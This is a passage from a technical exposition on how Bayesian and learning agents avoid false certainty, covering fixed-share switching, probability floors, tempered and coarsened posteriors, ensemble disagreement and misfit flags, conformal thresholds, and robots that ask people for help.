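The terms in the bound come from the prior of an agent that believes the true expert may change between observations with probability α. This agent gives a prior probability to every possible history of switches. For the history that the ideal forecaster chose, that prior is 1/N for the first expert, times α/(N − 1) for each of the m − 1 switches, times 1 − α for each of the T − m occasions without a switch. The agent's forecasts average over all histories, so the probability it gives the data is at least this prior multiplied by the probability that the ideal forecaster gave them. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the bound. Koolen and van Erven (2010) use the same argument in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*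 to prove a slightly weaker version.

Take 10,000 tosses in five stretches of 2,000, with a coin that alternates between a 60% and a 40% chance of heads. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule on the two models can do no better than the better of them, and over the whole series that model loses about 468 bits more than the ideal forecaster. Fixed share guarantees the following:

| Switching rate | Largest possible regret |
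|---|---|
| 1% | 172 bits |
| 0.1% | 55 bits |
| 0.04% (the actual rate) | 52 bits |
| 0.01% | 56 bits |

Setting the rate several times too low adds little loss in this example, but setting it far too high adds much more, because the last term of the bound grows with every toss on which nothing changes. According to Herbster and Warmuth, when the rate suits the data, the regret grows in proportion to k log n + k log(ℓ/k) for k switches among n experts over ℓ observations. Each switch therefore adds regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of experts and the typical segment length.

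Adamskiy and colleagues calculated the exact worst case for any single stretch of the data. For a stretch that starts after the first observation and contains s observations, it is

log₂((N − 1)/α) − (s − 1) log₂(1 − α) bits

For the two coin models and a rate of 1%, this means that over any 100 consecutive tosses the agent will lose at most 8.1 bits more than whichever model does better on those tosses. An agent without a floor that has seen 60 more heads than tails can lose up to 35 bits before it abandons the wrong model. Adamskiy and colleagues also proved that fixed share is optimal in this respect, because the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least as high as that of some version of fixed share. They found that two methods other researchers had designed on different principles are also forms of fixed share. One method adds experts that "sleep" until a given moment, and the other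 restarts the learning algorithm at every step.

The restart method is equivalent to using a switching rate that falls over time, which gives a floor of 1/(Nt) after t observations. With two models, the floor at the thousandth toss is 1 in 2,000, and the agent needs at most 19 tails in a row to return to even odds. Its regret on any stretch ending at that toss is at most log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. A floor can therefore shrink as data accumulate and still let the agent recover quickly, provided it shrinks in proportion to 1/t rather than exponentially like an ordinary posterior probability.

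Sharing weight equally among all experts is wasteful when the same few conditions keep recurring. Bousquet and Warmuth instead share weight according to the agent's past posteriors, so an expert that did well long ago keeps a higher floor than one that never did. If the data alternate among 3 experts out of 1,000, equal sharing uses about 10 bits per switch to identify the next expert. Their method uses about 27 bits once to identify the three and then 1.6 bits per switch, although it encodes the timing of the switches twice.

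A floor under an expert's weight also doesn't prevent false certainty within the expert. Koolen and van Erven note that experts that learn from data can be thrown off by segments that follow a different pattern. In their example, an expert tracking a quantity that rises at one rate loses track of it after learning from data that rise at another. They built versions of fixed share that reset what the experts have learned at every switch, and these have the same regret bound. For a set of Kalman filters, this would mean resetting each filter's mean and variance as well as the probability that the filter is right. The variance within a single filter needs its own floor.

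### Keeping a filter's variance above zero

A Kalman filter keeps listening as long as its variance P cannot shrink to zero. The standard safeguard is process noise, the name for the amount Q that the filter adds to P between readings. The variance then settles where each reading removes exactly as much as the noise adds:

P² / (P + R) = Q

where P is the variance just before the reading. If the measurement variance R is 1 and Q is zero, the gain after 1,000 observations is about 0.001, and it keeps falling. If Q is 0.01, P settles at 0.105 and the gain at 0.095. The filter still moves almost a tenth of the way towards each new reading, however many it has seen, and a reading loses half its influence after about seven more.

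The filter that wrongly assumed a robot was standing still fell about 5 metres behind it. Adding process noise with a variance of 1 square centimetre per step, which keeps the same ratio of Q to R, cuts the lag to about 10 centimetres and raises the filter's stated standard deviation from 3 millimetres to 3 centimetres. That is still too small, because process noise allows for random wobbling and the robot is travelling steadily in one direction. If the robot really were standing still, the added noise would make the estimate less accurate. Its actual error would stay at about 2.2 centimetres, compared with 0.3 centimetres after 1,000 readings without the noise.

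Covariance inflation multiplies the variance by a factor λ slightly above 1 instead of adding to it. For a single quantity that the filter assumes to be constant, the gain settles at 1 − 1/λ, so inflating the variance by 10% before each reading keeps the gain at 0.091. If no readings arrive for 100 steps, a process noise of 0.01 per step adds 1 to the variance, while 10% inflation multiplies it by nearly 14,000. Multiplication also cannot restore a variance that has already reached zero, which matters for the ensemble filters that weather forecasters use. Twenty simulated states can differ from their average in at most 19 independent directions, and inflation leaves the variance at zero in all the others. Adding random perturbations to the states can restore some of the missing variance.

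### Forgetting old evidence

A forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of all past evidence each time new evidence arrives. In the simple Kalman filter above, it does the same thing as inflating the variance by 1/γ. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, propose it for language-model agents that track how likely each of many claims is to be true. For each claim, the agent keeps a count a of supporting evidence and a count b of contrary evidence, and updates them with

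new a = γa + y

new b = γb + (1 − y)

where y is 1 for a supporting observation and 0 for a contrary one. The agent's estimate that the claim is true is a/(a + b). The total count cannot grow beyond 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the agent never has more confidence than about 100 observations would justify. Chong and colleagues conclude that the variance of the belief stays above a positive floor, which gives the agent a lasting reason to seek feedback.

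Their conclusion holds only if supporting and contrary evidence both keep arriving. Suppose both counts start at 1 and the agent sees 1,000 supporting observations in a row. Without forgetting, it estimates a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next observation will be contrary. With γ = 0.99, the contrary count decays to 0.00004, and the estimate falls to about 1 in 2 million. The agent has forgotten its prior along with the old data, which makes it far more certain than if it had forgotten nothing. It can avoid this by letting the counts decay towards their starting values instead of zero. The same 1,000 observations then leave the estimate at about 1 in 102.

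The two-model coin agent can also gradually forget old evidence by multiplying its log-odds by γ before adding the evidence from each toss. With γ = 0.9, its belief can never exceed 98.3%, the equivalent of ten heads, and after a long run of heads it takes seven tails in a row to bring that belief below 50%.

### Random particles

Programmers protect a particle filter from depletion by replacing a small fraction of the particles with new ones drawn uniformly at random from all possible states. On average, this is the same as mixing the belief with a uniform distribution. It lets a robot recover after someone has carried it to another room without its detecting the move, a standard test known as the kidnapped robot problem.

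If a filter replaces 2% of its 1,000 particles each round, it adds 20 random ones. With two rooms, the chance that all 20 miss a given room is about one in a million. With 100 equally likely locations, the chance that at least one lands in the right place is 18% per round, so it takes between five and six rounds on average. With 10,000 locations, it takes about 500 rounds. In a large space, random injection therefore guarantees a floor only in the long-run average, and most of the time the true state's probability is still exactly zero. It helps to draw the new particles from places that fit the latest reading, or to inject more of them when the readings start to fit the existing particles less well.

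### Does a floor break Bayes' rule?

A probability floor appears to discard information when it makes an agent report odds of 99 to 1 even though the evidence supports 37 billion to 1. It also overrides the result of Bayes' rule, which is supposed to be the only consistent way to revise probabilities.

The reply comes from the derivation of the regret bound, which shows that fixed share is exact Bayesian updating for a world in which the true model may change. Koolen and van Erven write it as a hidden Markov model, in which the agent cannot see the state (here, which model is true) and the state can change at random between observations. Before each observation, the state stays the same with probability 1 − α and is redrawn from the prior with probability α. Applying Bayes' rule to this larger model produces the floor, because a model that was wrong at one observation may be right at the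 next. Process noise has the same justification, because a filter that includes it is the correct Bayesian filter for a quantity that takes a random step between readings.

Clamping only approximates this. With two models and a switching rate of 1%, the exact rule also keeps the odds from exceeding 99 to 1, but it flattens the belief gradually instead of cutting it off.

The reply shows that a floor is consistent, but not that it is right. If the world never changes, a switching rate of 1% can add as much as 15.5 bits of loss over 1,000 tosses, compared with at most 1 bit for an agent that assumes a single fixed model. The switching assumption can also be misspecified, as the fair coin illustrates. Tossing a fair coin is equivalent to choosing between the 40% and 60% models at random before every toss. Fixed share can describe this process, but only at a switching rate of 50%, where the weights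 stay at one half and the forecast is always 50%. A rate of 1% wrongly assumes that the coin keeps the same bias for about a hundred tosses at a time. An agent that estimated the switching rate from the tosses, which Koolen and van Erven note is possible with little computation, would eventually approach 50% and predict correctly. This works because the larger model happens to contain the truth, which a designer cannot usually count on when choosing how high to set a floor.

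### Outlandish hypotheses with enormous stakes

A floor can also make an agent that maximizes expected value give in to implausible threats. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small payment and claims that refusing will cause vast harm. Suppose the payment is 10 points and the threatened loss is 10^15 points. An agent that gives the claim a probability of 10^−20 expects to lose a hundred-thousandth of a point by refusing, so it refuses. If a floor raises the probability to one in a million, the expected loss becomes a billion points and the agent pays.

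Agents without floors can face the same problem if the stakes in a story grow faster than its probability falls. A floor makes the problem worse because the probability stops falling there, however absurd the story becomes, so the stranger can always win by naming a larger number. Evidence can't push the probability below the floor either, so it can never settle the matter.

One reply is that a floor cannot apply to every hypothesis. Probabilities add up to one, so a floor of 1% leaves room for at most 100 hypotheses, and a floor of one in a million for at most a million. A stranger can invent any number of stories, so the designer has to choose which hypotheses get a floor. Floors are easiest to defend on short lists of ordinary possibilities with limited consequences, such as whether a cube of space contains an obstacle. Such a list excludes the mugger's claim only if new claims are not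 added automatically, but an agent that refuses all additions may miss a real danger that nobody foresaw.

A more flexible answer is to share weight in proportion to the prior instead of equally. Koolen and van Erven's version of fixed share allows this, and the term for choosing an expert in its regret bound is −log of that expert's prior probability instead of the same value for every expert. If the agent redistributes 2% of the weight, a hypothesis with a prior of 10^−20 has a floor of only 2 × 10^−22, so the floor doesn't help the mugger. But the agent takes longer to recognize an improbable hypothesis that turns out to be true, since it has about 72 bits of evidence to make up instead of 6 or 7. Someone also still has to choose priors that fall fast enough as the claimed stakes rise, which was the original problem.

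Some defenders of floors argue from symmetry that for every hypothesis in which refusing to pay causes a disaster, there is another in which paying causes an equal one. If both have the same floor probability, their enormous stakes cancel out. But they cancel exactly only if the agent's list includes both hypotheses with equal stakes, and even a small mismatch between stakes that large would decide the agent's choice.

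Capping the stakes is more robust. If no outcome can count for more than a loss of 1,000 points, a hypothesis at a floor of one in a million can shift the expected value by only a thousandth of a point. A higher floor requires a lower cap. At a floor of 1%, the same capped loss shifts the expected value by 10 points, exactly the amount the stranger demands. A cap also makes the agent indifferent between a disaster at the limit and one a thousand times worse.

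The agent could instead use the floored probabilities only for learning and the unfloored ones for choosing. It would then ignore the mugger and still recover quickly when the world changes, but it would act on its false certainty in the meantime. If the floor instead counts fully in every choice, it can permanently rule out any action whose tolerated risk is lower than the floor. Of these replies, prior-weighted sharing combined with capped stakes most limits the mugger's influence while keeping some doubt in the agent's decisions.

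## Giving the evidence less weight

A floor takes effect only once a belief has become extreme. Tempering acts earlier, on every observation, by raising the likelihood to a power w, usually between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the agent never learns. Statisticians call w the learning rate. At w = 0.1, an agent needs ten reports to change its beliefs as much as one report normally would.

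For the agent that judges a fair coin with the models "heads 40%" and "heads 60%", the typical log-odds after 1,000 tosses are about 12.8 in natural logarithms, or 370,000 to 1. With w = 0.1 they fall to about 1.3, which is 3.6 to 1, or 78% for the leading model. But a fixed w only delays false certainty, because typical log-odds still grow with the square root of the number of tosses. With w = 0.1 they reach 12.8 at 100,000 tosses. In general, a power of w multiplies the number of tosses needed to reach a given level of false certainty by 1/w².

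Tempering also doesn't speed up recovery the way a floor does. It shrinks the evidence for both models equally, so it doesn't change which one is ahead or how many tails it takes to cancel a surplus of heads.

### A power that shrinks as data accumulate

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, proposed a power that falls as the number of observations n grows:

w = 1 / (1 + n/α)

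The effective sample size is w × n. It is close to n when there are few observations, and it never exceeds α. The table shows the coin agent's typical log-odds, in natural logarithms. A value of 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence.

| Tosses | Bayes' rule | Fixed w = 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 40.5 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 128 | 12.8 | 0.13 |
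| 1,000,000 | 405 | 40.5 | 0.04 |

The coarsened belief is typically most lopsided at 100 tosses, when it puts about 88% on one model. It then moves back towards 50% on each model, because w falls faster than the surplus of heads or tails grows, and the forecast correctly returns to 50%. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the belief settles near 3,325 to 1, the odds that 60 heads in 100 tosses would give, so the agent keeps a little doubt however long it watches.

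Miller and Dunson derive this power from Bayes' rule by conditioning on weaker information. They suppose that clean data follow the model exactly, but the agent sees a slightly corrupted copy. The agent therefore conditions on the clean and observed data being close rather than equal, meaning that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their frequencies is below some threshold. The threshold is unknown, so the agent gives it an exponential prior with a mean of 1/α. The result is approximately the tempered posterior above.

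The choice of α therefore depends on how much corruption the agent should tolerate. For a fair coin, tolerating a shift of ε in the share of heads implies α = 1/(2ε²). Miller and Dunson tested "the coin is fair" against "the coin has some other bias" with a tolerance of two percentage points, which makes α 1,250. When the tosses came up heads 51% of the time, the standard posterior eventually rejected the fair coin. By their formulas, after 100,000 tosses at exactly that rate, the probability of a fair coin is about one in two million under the standard posterior and about 96% under the coarsened posterior. At 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability of a fair coin falls to about 0.3%.

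They also generated data from two lopsided clusters and fitted a model that assumes symmetrical, bell-shaped ones. The standard posterior kept adding clusters as the sample grew, while the coarsened one settled on two. The main disadvantage they acknowledge is that the coarsened posterior can be too vague if the model is less wrong than expected.

### Choosing the power

If the agent knew how wrong its model was, it could sometimes calculate the right w. For example, the agent that assumed a standard deviation of 1 when the real figure was 3 should use w = 1/9, the ratio of the assumed variance to the real one. Using this weight would correct its 95% intervals. Usually nobody knows the real variance, so researchers have developed ways to choose w from the data.

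Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values for w. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes a tempered posterior from the points so far, and records the average logarithmic loss on the next point of a single model drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the w with the lowest total loss. The algorithm scores single models rather than the more obvious choice, the averaged forecast of all the models, because a blend of poor models can forecast well and hide how poor they are.

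Grünwald and van Ommen tested SafeBayes on data where the correct answer was a flat line. They tossed a simulated coin for each point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The models were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. With 100 points, standard Bayesian averaging fitted a curve that followed the noise and predicted badly, even though about half the points lay exactly on the correct line. SafeBayes set w to about 0.4 and predicted well. Standard averaging also did well when it used only the noisy points, so the exact points had caused the problem.

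Grünwald and van Ommen's explanation is that a blend of complicated curves can match the uneven noise better than any single model in the set. Bayes' rule favours the blend because its logarithmic loss is low, even though its curve is wrong. Choosing w by the averaged forecast did not help, because it favoured values close to 1. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than standard averaging, and sometimes did better. Grünwald and van Ommen say that more study is needed to find out whether real data cause similar failures.

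SafeBayes would not reliably help the coin agent. The agent's two models are equally wrong, so every w has the same expected total, and chance decides which w is chosen. Scoring the averaged forecast would work better for the coin, because that forecast is best when the weights stay at one half, but neither criterion suits both problems.

Other methods choose w based on the width of the posterior. One matches that width to the spread of estimates from refitting the model to randomly reweighted data, a form of the bootstrap. Another, by Syring and Martin, targets coverage, the share of cases in which a region contains the right value. It resamples the data many times, computes a 95% region for each resample, and counts how many of these regions contain the estimate from the original data. If fewer than 95% do, it lowers w.

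*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested these three methods and a fourth, which matches the expected information gained from the data. All four worked when the misspecification was mild. When the model's variance was badly wrong, the coverage of SafeBayes and information matching fell well below 95%, while the coverage of the other two stayed close to 95%. In regressions where the noise depended strongly on an input, only Syring and Martin's algorithm reached 95%. None of the four worked for a severely misspecified logistic regression. Wu and Martin solved this by replacing the likelihood with a loss function that directly defined the quantity they wanted to estimate.

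Coverage was their main measure, so the algorithm designed for coverage unsurprisingly did best. An agent that needs accurate forecasts may need a different w, or the choice of w may hardly matter. In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) choose w from held-out data and use different criteria for estimation and prediction. They cite a result by McLatchie and colleagues that forecasts become insensitive to w as the training data grow, provided w stays within a bounded range.

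Most of these methods also require fitting the model many times. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, needed a method that takes less computation, because a single fit of their model of how word meanings change can take hours. They simulate new datasets from the fitted model and compare how well the model fits the simulated and real data. They then choose the lowest w at which a test does not reject the match at the 10% level. This improved predictions in all their examples, but they call the work exploratory and say it is easy to construct cases where the method fails.

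### What a single exponent cannot fix

A model can be wrong about different quantities by different amounts. Suppose an agent estimates two averages and assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both, but the true values are 3 and 1. The correct weight w is 1/9 for the first average and 1 for the second. If the agent uses 1/9 for both, the first interval is correct and the second is three times too wide. Jewson objects more generally that a single learning rate cannot usually correct the width for every parameter. He points to methods that adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood directly, or replace it with an expression that includes an estimate of how much its slope varies.

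Tempering also changes the width of a belief but doesn't improve the agent's model. Thomas and Corander (2019), in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, took a model that greatly understated the spread of the data and tempered it using a w of about one in a million. When the real data followed a bell curve, a program trained to distinguish real data from the model's predictions found no significant difference. When the data followed a distribution with heavier tails, the program could still distinguish the two at the best w.

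Tempering slows learning when the model is right. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the standard agent needs about 57 tosses on average to reach 99% confidence in the correct model. With w = 0.1 it needs about 570. The coarsened agent needs about 130 with α = 100, but with α = 50 it would typically never reach 99%. The delay is worth accepting if a wrong action would be disastrous and waiting does little harm, but it is a serious drawback if the agent must act quickly.

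### Bagging and stacking

An agent can check how much its conclusion depends on the particular data it happened to get, instead of choosing an exponent. The bagged posterior does this by averaging the posteriors from datasets resampled with replacement from the original. Huggins and Miller (2020) found in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* that this makes model comparison more stable when the models are misspecified.

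Suppose the coin agent sees 100 more heads than tails in 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus. Bayes' rule makes it practically certain of "60%". The average posterior over resamples of 10,000 tosses is only about 84%, because many of them have more tails than heads. With resamples of 1,000 tosses it is 62%, and with 100 tosses it is 54%. This is why Huggins and Miller recommend that the size of the resamples grow more slowly than the dataset when choosing between models. They recommend larger resamples for estimating parameters and making predictions. In *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019), they report better predictions than the standard posterior under significant misspecification, and equally good or better results when the model was correct. The agent has to keep its data and recompute its beliefs many times, which may be impractical while it is acting.

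Stacking looks for the mixture of models that forecasts best, without trying to identify the true one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* for cases where none of the models is true, a situation in which they consider ordinary Bayesian averaging flawed. Each model forecasts every data point after being fitted to all the other points, and the method then finds the weights that give the combined forecasts the best total score.

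For the coin, the best mixture's forecast equals the observed share of heads. After 1,000 tosses with 516 heads, stacking puts 58% of the weight on the "60%" model, while Bayes' rule makes that model almost certain. The stacking weights approach one half as the tosses accumulate. But they are not the probabilities that the models are true, and they have no floor. If 61% of the tosses are heads, the "60%" model gets all the weight.

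Mixing models also cannot make up for every model missing from the set. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes that weighted averages of forecasts cannot reproduce data that arise in other ways, such as by adding two random quantities. For example, averaging two models that each describe one source of error does not produce a model of the errors' sum.

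### Doubting the source

Another reason to discount evidence is that it may not come from the process the agent has in mind. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, represent this doubt with a trust level τ and an alternative theory of where the signal came from:

perceived likelihood = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood

Their example is a message asking for money. A relative sends one with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000. Both likelihood ratios are 2, so a trusting agent that starts from even odds draws the same conclusion from either message. But a scammer always asks for money. If the agent starts with a 1% chance that it is dealing with a scammer, the message still raises the odds that the sender is in need to 1.97 to 1 for the relative, but only to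 1.01 to 1 for the acquaintance.

Bayes' rule normally satisfies homogeneity, meaning that only the ratios of the likelihoods matter, not how rare the signal was. Noor and Yang prove that an agent that drops this condition but keeps their other axioms of Bayesian updating must act as if it were using the formula above. It is therefore still Bayesian, but unsure how the signal was generated. Tempering keeps homogeneity, so it would treat the two messages alike. It violates another of their axioms, under which an agent that prefers an option under either of two signal processes should also prefer it when it doesn't know which one is operating.

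Whether distrust prevents collapse depends on what the agent doubts. Suppose the coin agent thinks each toss has a separate 50% chance of having come from a fair coin. Its two models then become 45% and 55%, which is almost the same as tempering with w = 0.5, and the agent still collapses. If it instead gives a 1% chance to all the tosses having come from a fair coin, 1,000 tosses with 516 heads favor the fair coin over the 60% model by about 20 bits. The agent then concludes that the tosses contain no information about which of its two models is right and stays at 50% on each, but this works only because the coin really is fair.

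Distrusting evidence can also reinforce what an agent already believes. Suppose the robot with the 80%-reliable window camera is already 90% sure that it is in the kitchen. If it gives each report a 50% chance of being random, it discounts a surprising "no window" more than an expected "window". Even if its initial 90% is well calibrated, its belief that it is in the kitchen will average 91.4% after one report. If it fully trusted the camera, the average would stay at 90%.

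## Flags that hold back action when models disagree or fit badly

An ambiguity flag restricts an agent's actions instead of changing its belief. To build one, a designer has to choose a measure of how far the models can be trusted, a threshold for that measure, and a fallback action.

### Measuring disagreement

Agents that use neural networks usually get their rival models from a deep ensemble. The designer trains the same network several times, with different random starting values and the data in a different order, and uses the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that this method does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training data. The spread reveals an unfamiliar input only if the networks respond to it differently, which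 the designer has to test.

For numerical predictions, such as a robot's next position, the spread can be the standard deviation of the members' predictions or the largest gap between any two of them. Some systems use a similar number that measures risk rather than disagreement. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation that any single member predicts, which is high wherever a member predicts noisy outcomes, even if all the members agree.

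For probabilities, the usual measure splits the entropy of the agent's overall forecast in two:

entropy of the averaged forecast = average entropy of the models' forecasts + mutual information

The average entropy is the risk that would remain if the agent knew which model was right. The mutual information is how much the agent can expect to learn from the next observation about which model is right. It is zero when all the models make the same forecast.

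| Models of the coin | Entropy of the averaged forecast (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads 50%" alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads 40%" and "heads 60%", equal weights | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| "Always heads" and "always tails", equal weights | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Heads 40%" and "heads 60%", 99% on one | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.0012 |

The first three agents all forecast a 50% chance of heads, so a flag based on total entropy would treat them alike. Mutual information tells them apart. (In nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, the figures for the 40% and 60% models are 0.020 and 0.0008.)

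The last row shows why a disagreement flag fails after a collapse. Once one model holds 99% of the weight, the mutual information is 4% of its initial value, and a flag raised at the start comes down. A floor of 1% doesn't prevent this, since it produces the weights in that row. Coarsening with α = 100 does better, because the agent is back near equal weights after a million tosses and its mutual information is again near 0.029 bits.

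A measure that ignores the weights has the opposite fault. The two forecasts are always 20 percentage points apart, so the flag would stay up even if the coin landed heads 60% of the time and the agent had watched a million tosses.

### Measuring misfit

Misfit compares the models with the observations instead of with one another. An observation's surprise is its logarithmic loss, and a model's entropy is the average surprise to expect if the model is true. For a model that gives heads a 60% probability, the entropy is 0.971 bits per toss. If the coin is actually fair, that model's average surprise is 1.029 bits per toss.

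For a coin, this check means counting heads. Suppose 516 of 1,000 tosses land heads, which makes the agent almost certain of "60%". That model predicts 600 heads with a standard error of 15.5, so the count is 5.4 standard errors too low. With exactly 500 heads, it would be 6.5 standard errors too low. If the model were true, a gap of even 5.4 standard errors would occur less than once in ten million datasets. The agent can detect this misfit without having the true model, because the check compares the model with the data instead of with the agent's other model.

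But the check takes time to work. On a fair coin, the agent first becomes 99% sure of one model after 144 tosses on average. By then, the count is typically only 1.4 standard errors from that model's forecast. A flag with a limit of three standard errors can't go up before about the 216th toss, though it is up by the 400th in most cases. So for a while the agent is sure of a false model, with its disagreement flag already down and its misfit flag not yet up.

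A check also detects only the kind of error it tests for. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, counting heads won't reveal a problem with the model "heads 50%", but counting how often the result changes from one toss to the next will. Designers of predictive checks therefore choose several features of the data, simulate many datasets from the model, and see whether the real data look unusual on any of those features. Testing too often causes false alarms. An agent that checks after every toss with a fixed limit of three standard errors will eventually flag even a true model. A limit that widens slowly as tosses accumulate avoids this.

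An agent can raise a misfit flag only after a forecast has failed, but it can measure how much its models disagree about an action before taking it. This is a good reason to use both.

### Choosing the threshold

The engineer C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose an error costs E, abstaining costs A, and a correct action costs nothing. An agent that is right with probability p loses (1 − p)E on average by acting and A by abstaining. It should therefore abstain when (1 − p)E is greater than A, which means when

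p < 1 − A/E

In the example of the tiger behind one of two doors, opening the wrong door scores 110 points less than opening the right one, and listening scores 11 points less. The threshold is therefore 1 − 11/110, or 90%, which matches the earlier figure for an agent with one action left.

Chow's rule works only if p is right. It would have let the agent that overrated its hearing open a door.

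Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past results instead of trusting the model's stated probabilities. Someone collects, say, 400 cases with known answers and scores each one as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the next case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 401. Since 85% of 401 is 340.85, the new score has at least an 85% chance of being among the lowest 341. The agent therefore uses the 341st-lowest old score as its limit. If that score is 0.7, the agent keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. The kept answers will include the correct one in at least 85% of new cases, however badly calibrated the model is.

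That 85% is an average over all cases. If nine cases in ten are easy and the agent keeps the correct answer in 90% of them, it can lose the correct answer in 60% of the hard ones and still meet the target.

A designer can calibrate a disagreement flag in the same way, by collecting situations known to be safe and setting the threshold so that 95% of them stay below it. This limits false alarms to about 5% but doesn't limit how many dangerous situations the flag will miss. *UNIQ* (2026) applies conformal calibration to ensemble disagreement because the scale of that disagreement depends on the task. A threshold that works for one robot may therefore not work for another.

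A flag also needs one threshold for going up and a lower one for coming down. This is called hysteresis, and thermostats use it too. If the flag's score hovers around a single threshold with independent noise at every step, the flag changes on half of all steps, and a robot obeying it would lurch. If the flag goes up at one standard deviation above the middle and comes down at one below, it changes on 16% of steps. With two standard deviations, it changes on 2%. The fallback action can also lower the score. A robot that slows down doesn't need to predict as far ahead, so its models' predictions move closer together. With a single threshold, the robot would immediately speed up and raise the flag again.

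### What a raised flag changes

Models usually disagree more about some actions than others, so the agent can mask actions individually. It picks the best action whose disagreement is below the threshold and uses the fallback only if there are none. Misfit casts doubt on the whole model, so a misfit flag normally removes every risky action at once.

Gathering more data when models disagree can backfire if none of them is true. If the coin agent keeps tossing until its models no longer disagree, it will toss about 144 times, become 99% sure of a wrong model, and lower the flag. An agent that gathers data to settle a disagreement should therefore also pass a misfit check before it acts.

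### Treating unknown territory as a disaster

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used disagreement between models in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from a fixed set of recordings. The agent cannot try anything out, so it learns a model of the environment and practises inside that. In doing so, it tends to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a strange movement propels a walking robot forward, the agent will learn to make that movement.

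In theory, Kidambi and colleagues' detector marks a state-action pair as known only if the model's forecast is guaranteed to lie within a total variation distance α of the truth. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Nobody can check this condition directly, because the truth is unknown. In practice, they trained four networks, measured the largest gap between any two predictions of the next state, and compared it with a threshold that they tuned.

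When the gap is too large, the imagined run jumps to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a penalty at every step. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, these endless penalties add up to 100 times a single one. The agent therefore learns to stay where the four networks agree. The flag operates only during these imagined runs, and the finished policy runs without it.

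Kidambi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with five sets of recordings for each. It had the best score in 12 of the 20 combinations, against 5 for the next-best method. On a separate benchmark, D4RL, where an expert scores 100, it averaged 64 and the runner-up averaged 55. Practising in the learned model without the flag worked well at first, but performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds. The flag couldn't make up for poor recordings. On the four-legged robot, the method scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from random movements.

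They also proved that a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its real value by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. (A further term covers errors about the starting state.) With γ = 0.99 and α = 1%, this comes to 198R. The total value always lies between −100R and 100R, so the guarantee is nearly empty. To bring the bound down to 2R, α would have to be about one in ten thousand, and nothing connects the tuned threshold to any value of α. The experiments are more reassuring than the theorem, since the value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real one.

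Later methods make the pessimism more flexible. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) groups MOReL with methods that penalize uncertain predictions and set the degree of pessimism with a single number, and it pursues an alternative without such a penalty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* notes that the penalty needs careful tuning and can restrict exploration once the agent can try things out. Its method therefore trains policies ranging from cautious to bold and chooses among them based on the agent's current state.

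### Asking a person to choose

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. For example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps those above a threshold set by conformal prediction. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

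Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for tasks with one step and 4 hours for tasks with several. Calibration is harder for tasks with several steps because the robot's earlier actions affect which situations it meets later. The researchers therefore treated each whole task as one case and scored it by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the entire task.

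A real robot arm sorted toy food in 50 trials per method, following preferences that the language model only partly knew. KnowNo's target success rate was 75%. The uncalibrated rule adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, which was set so that the rule's planning success matched KnowNo's.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
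| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate, and calibration cut the number of questions by about a fifth. But the robot still had to ask at least once in nearly every trial.

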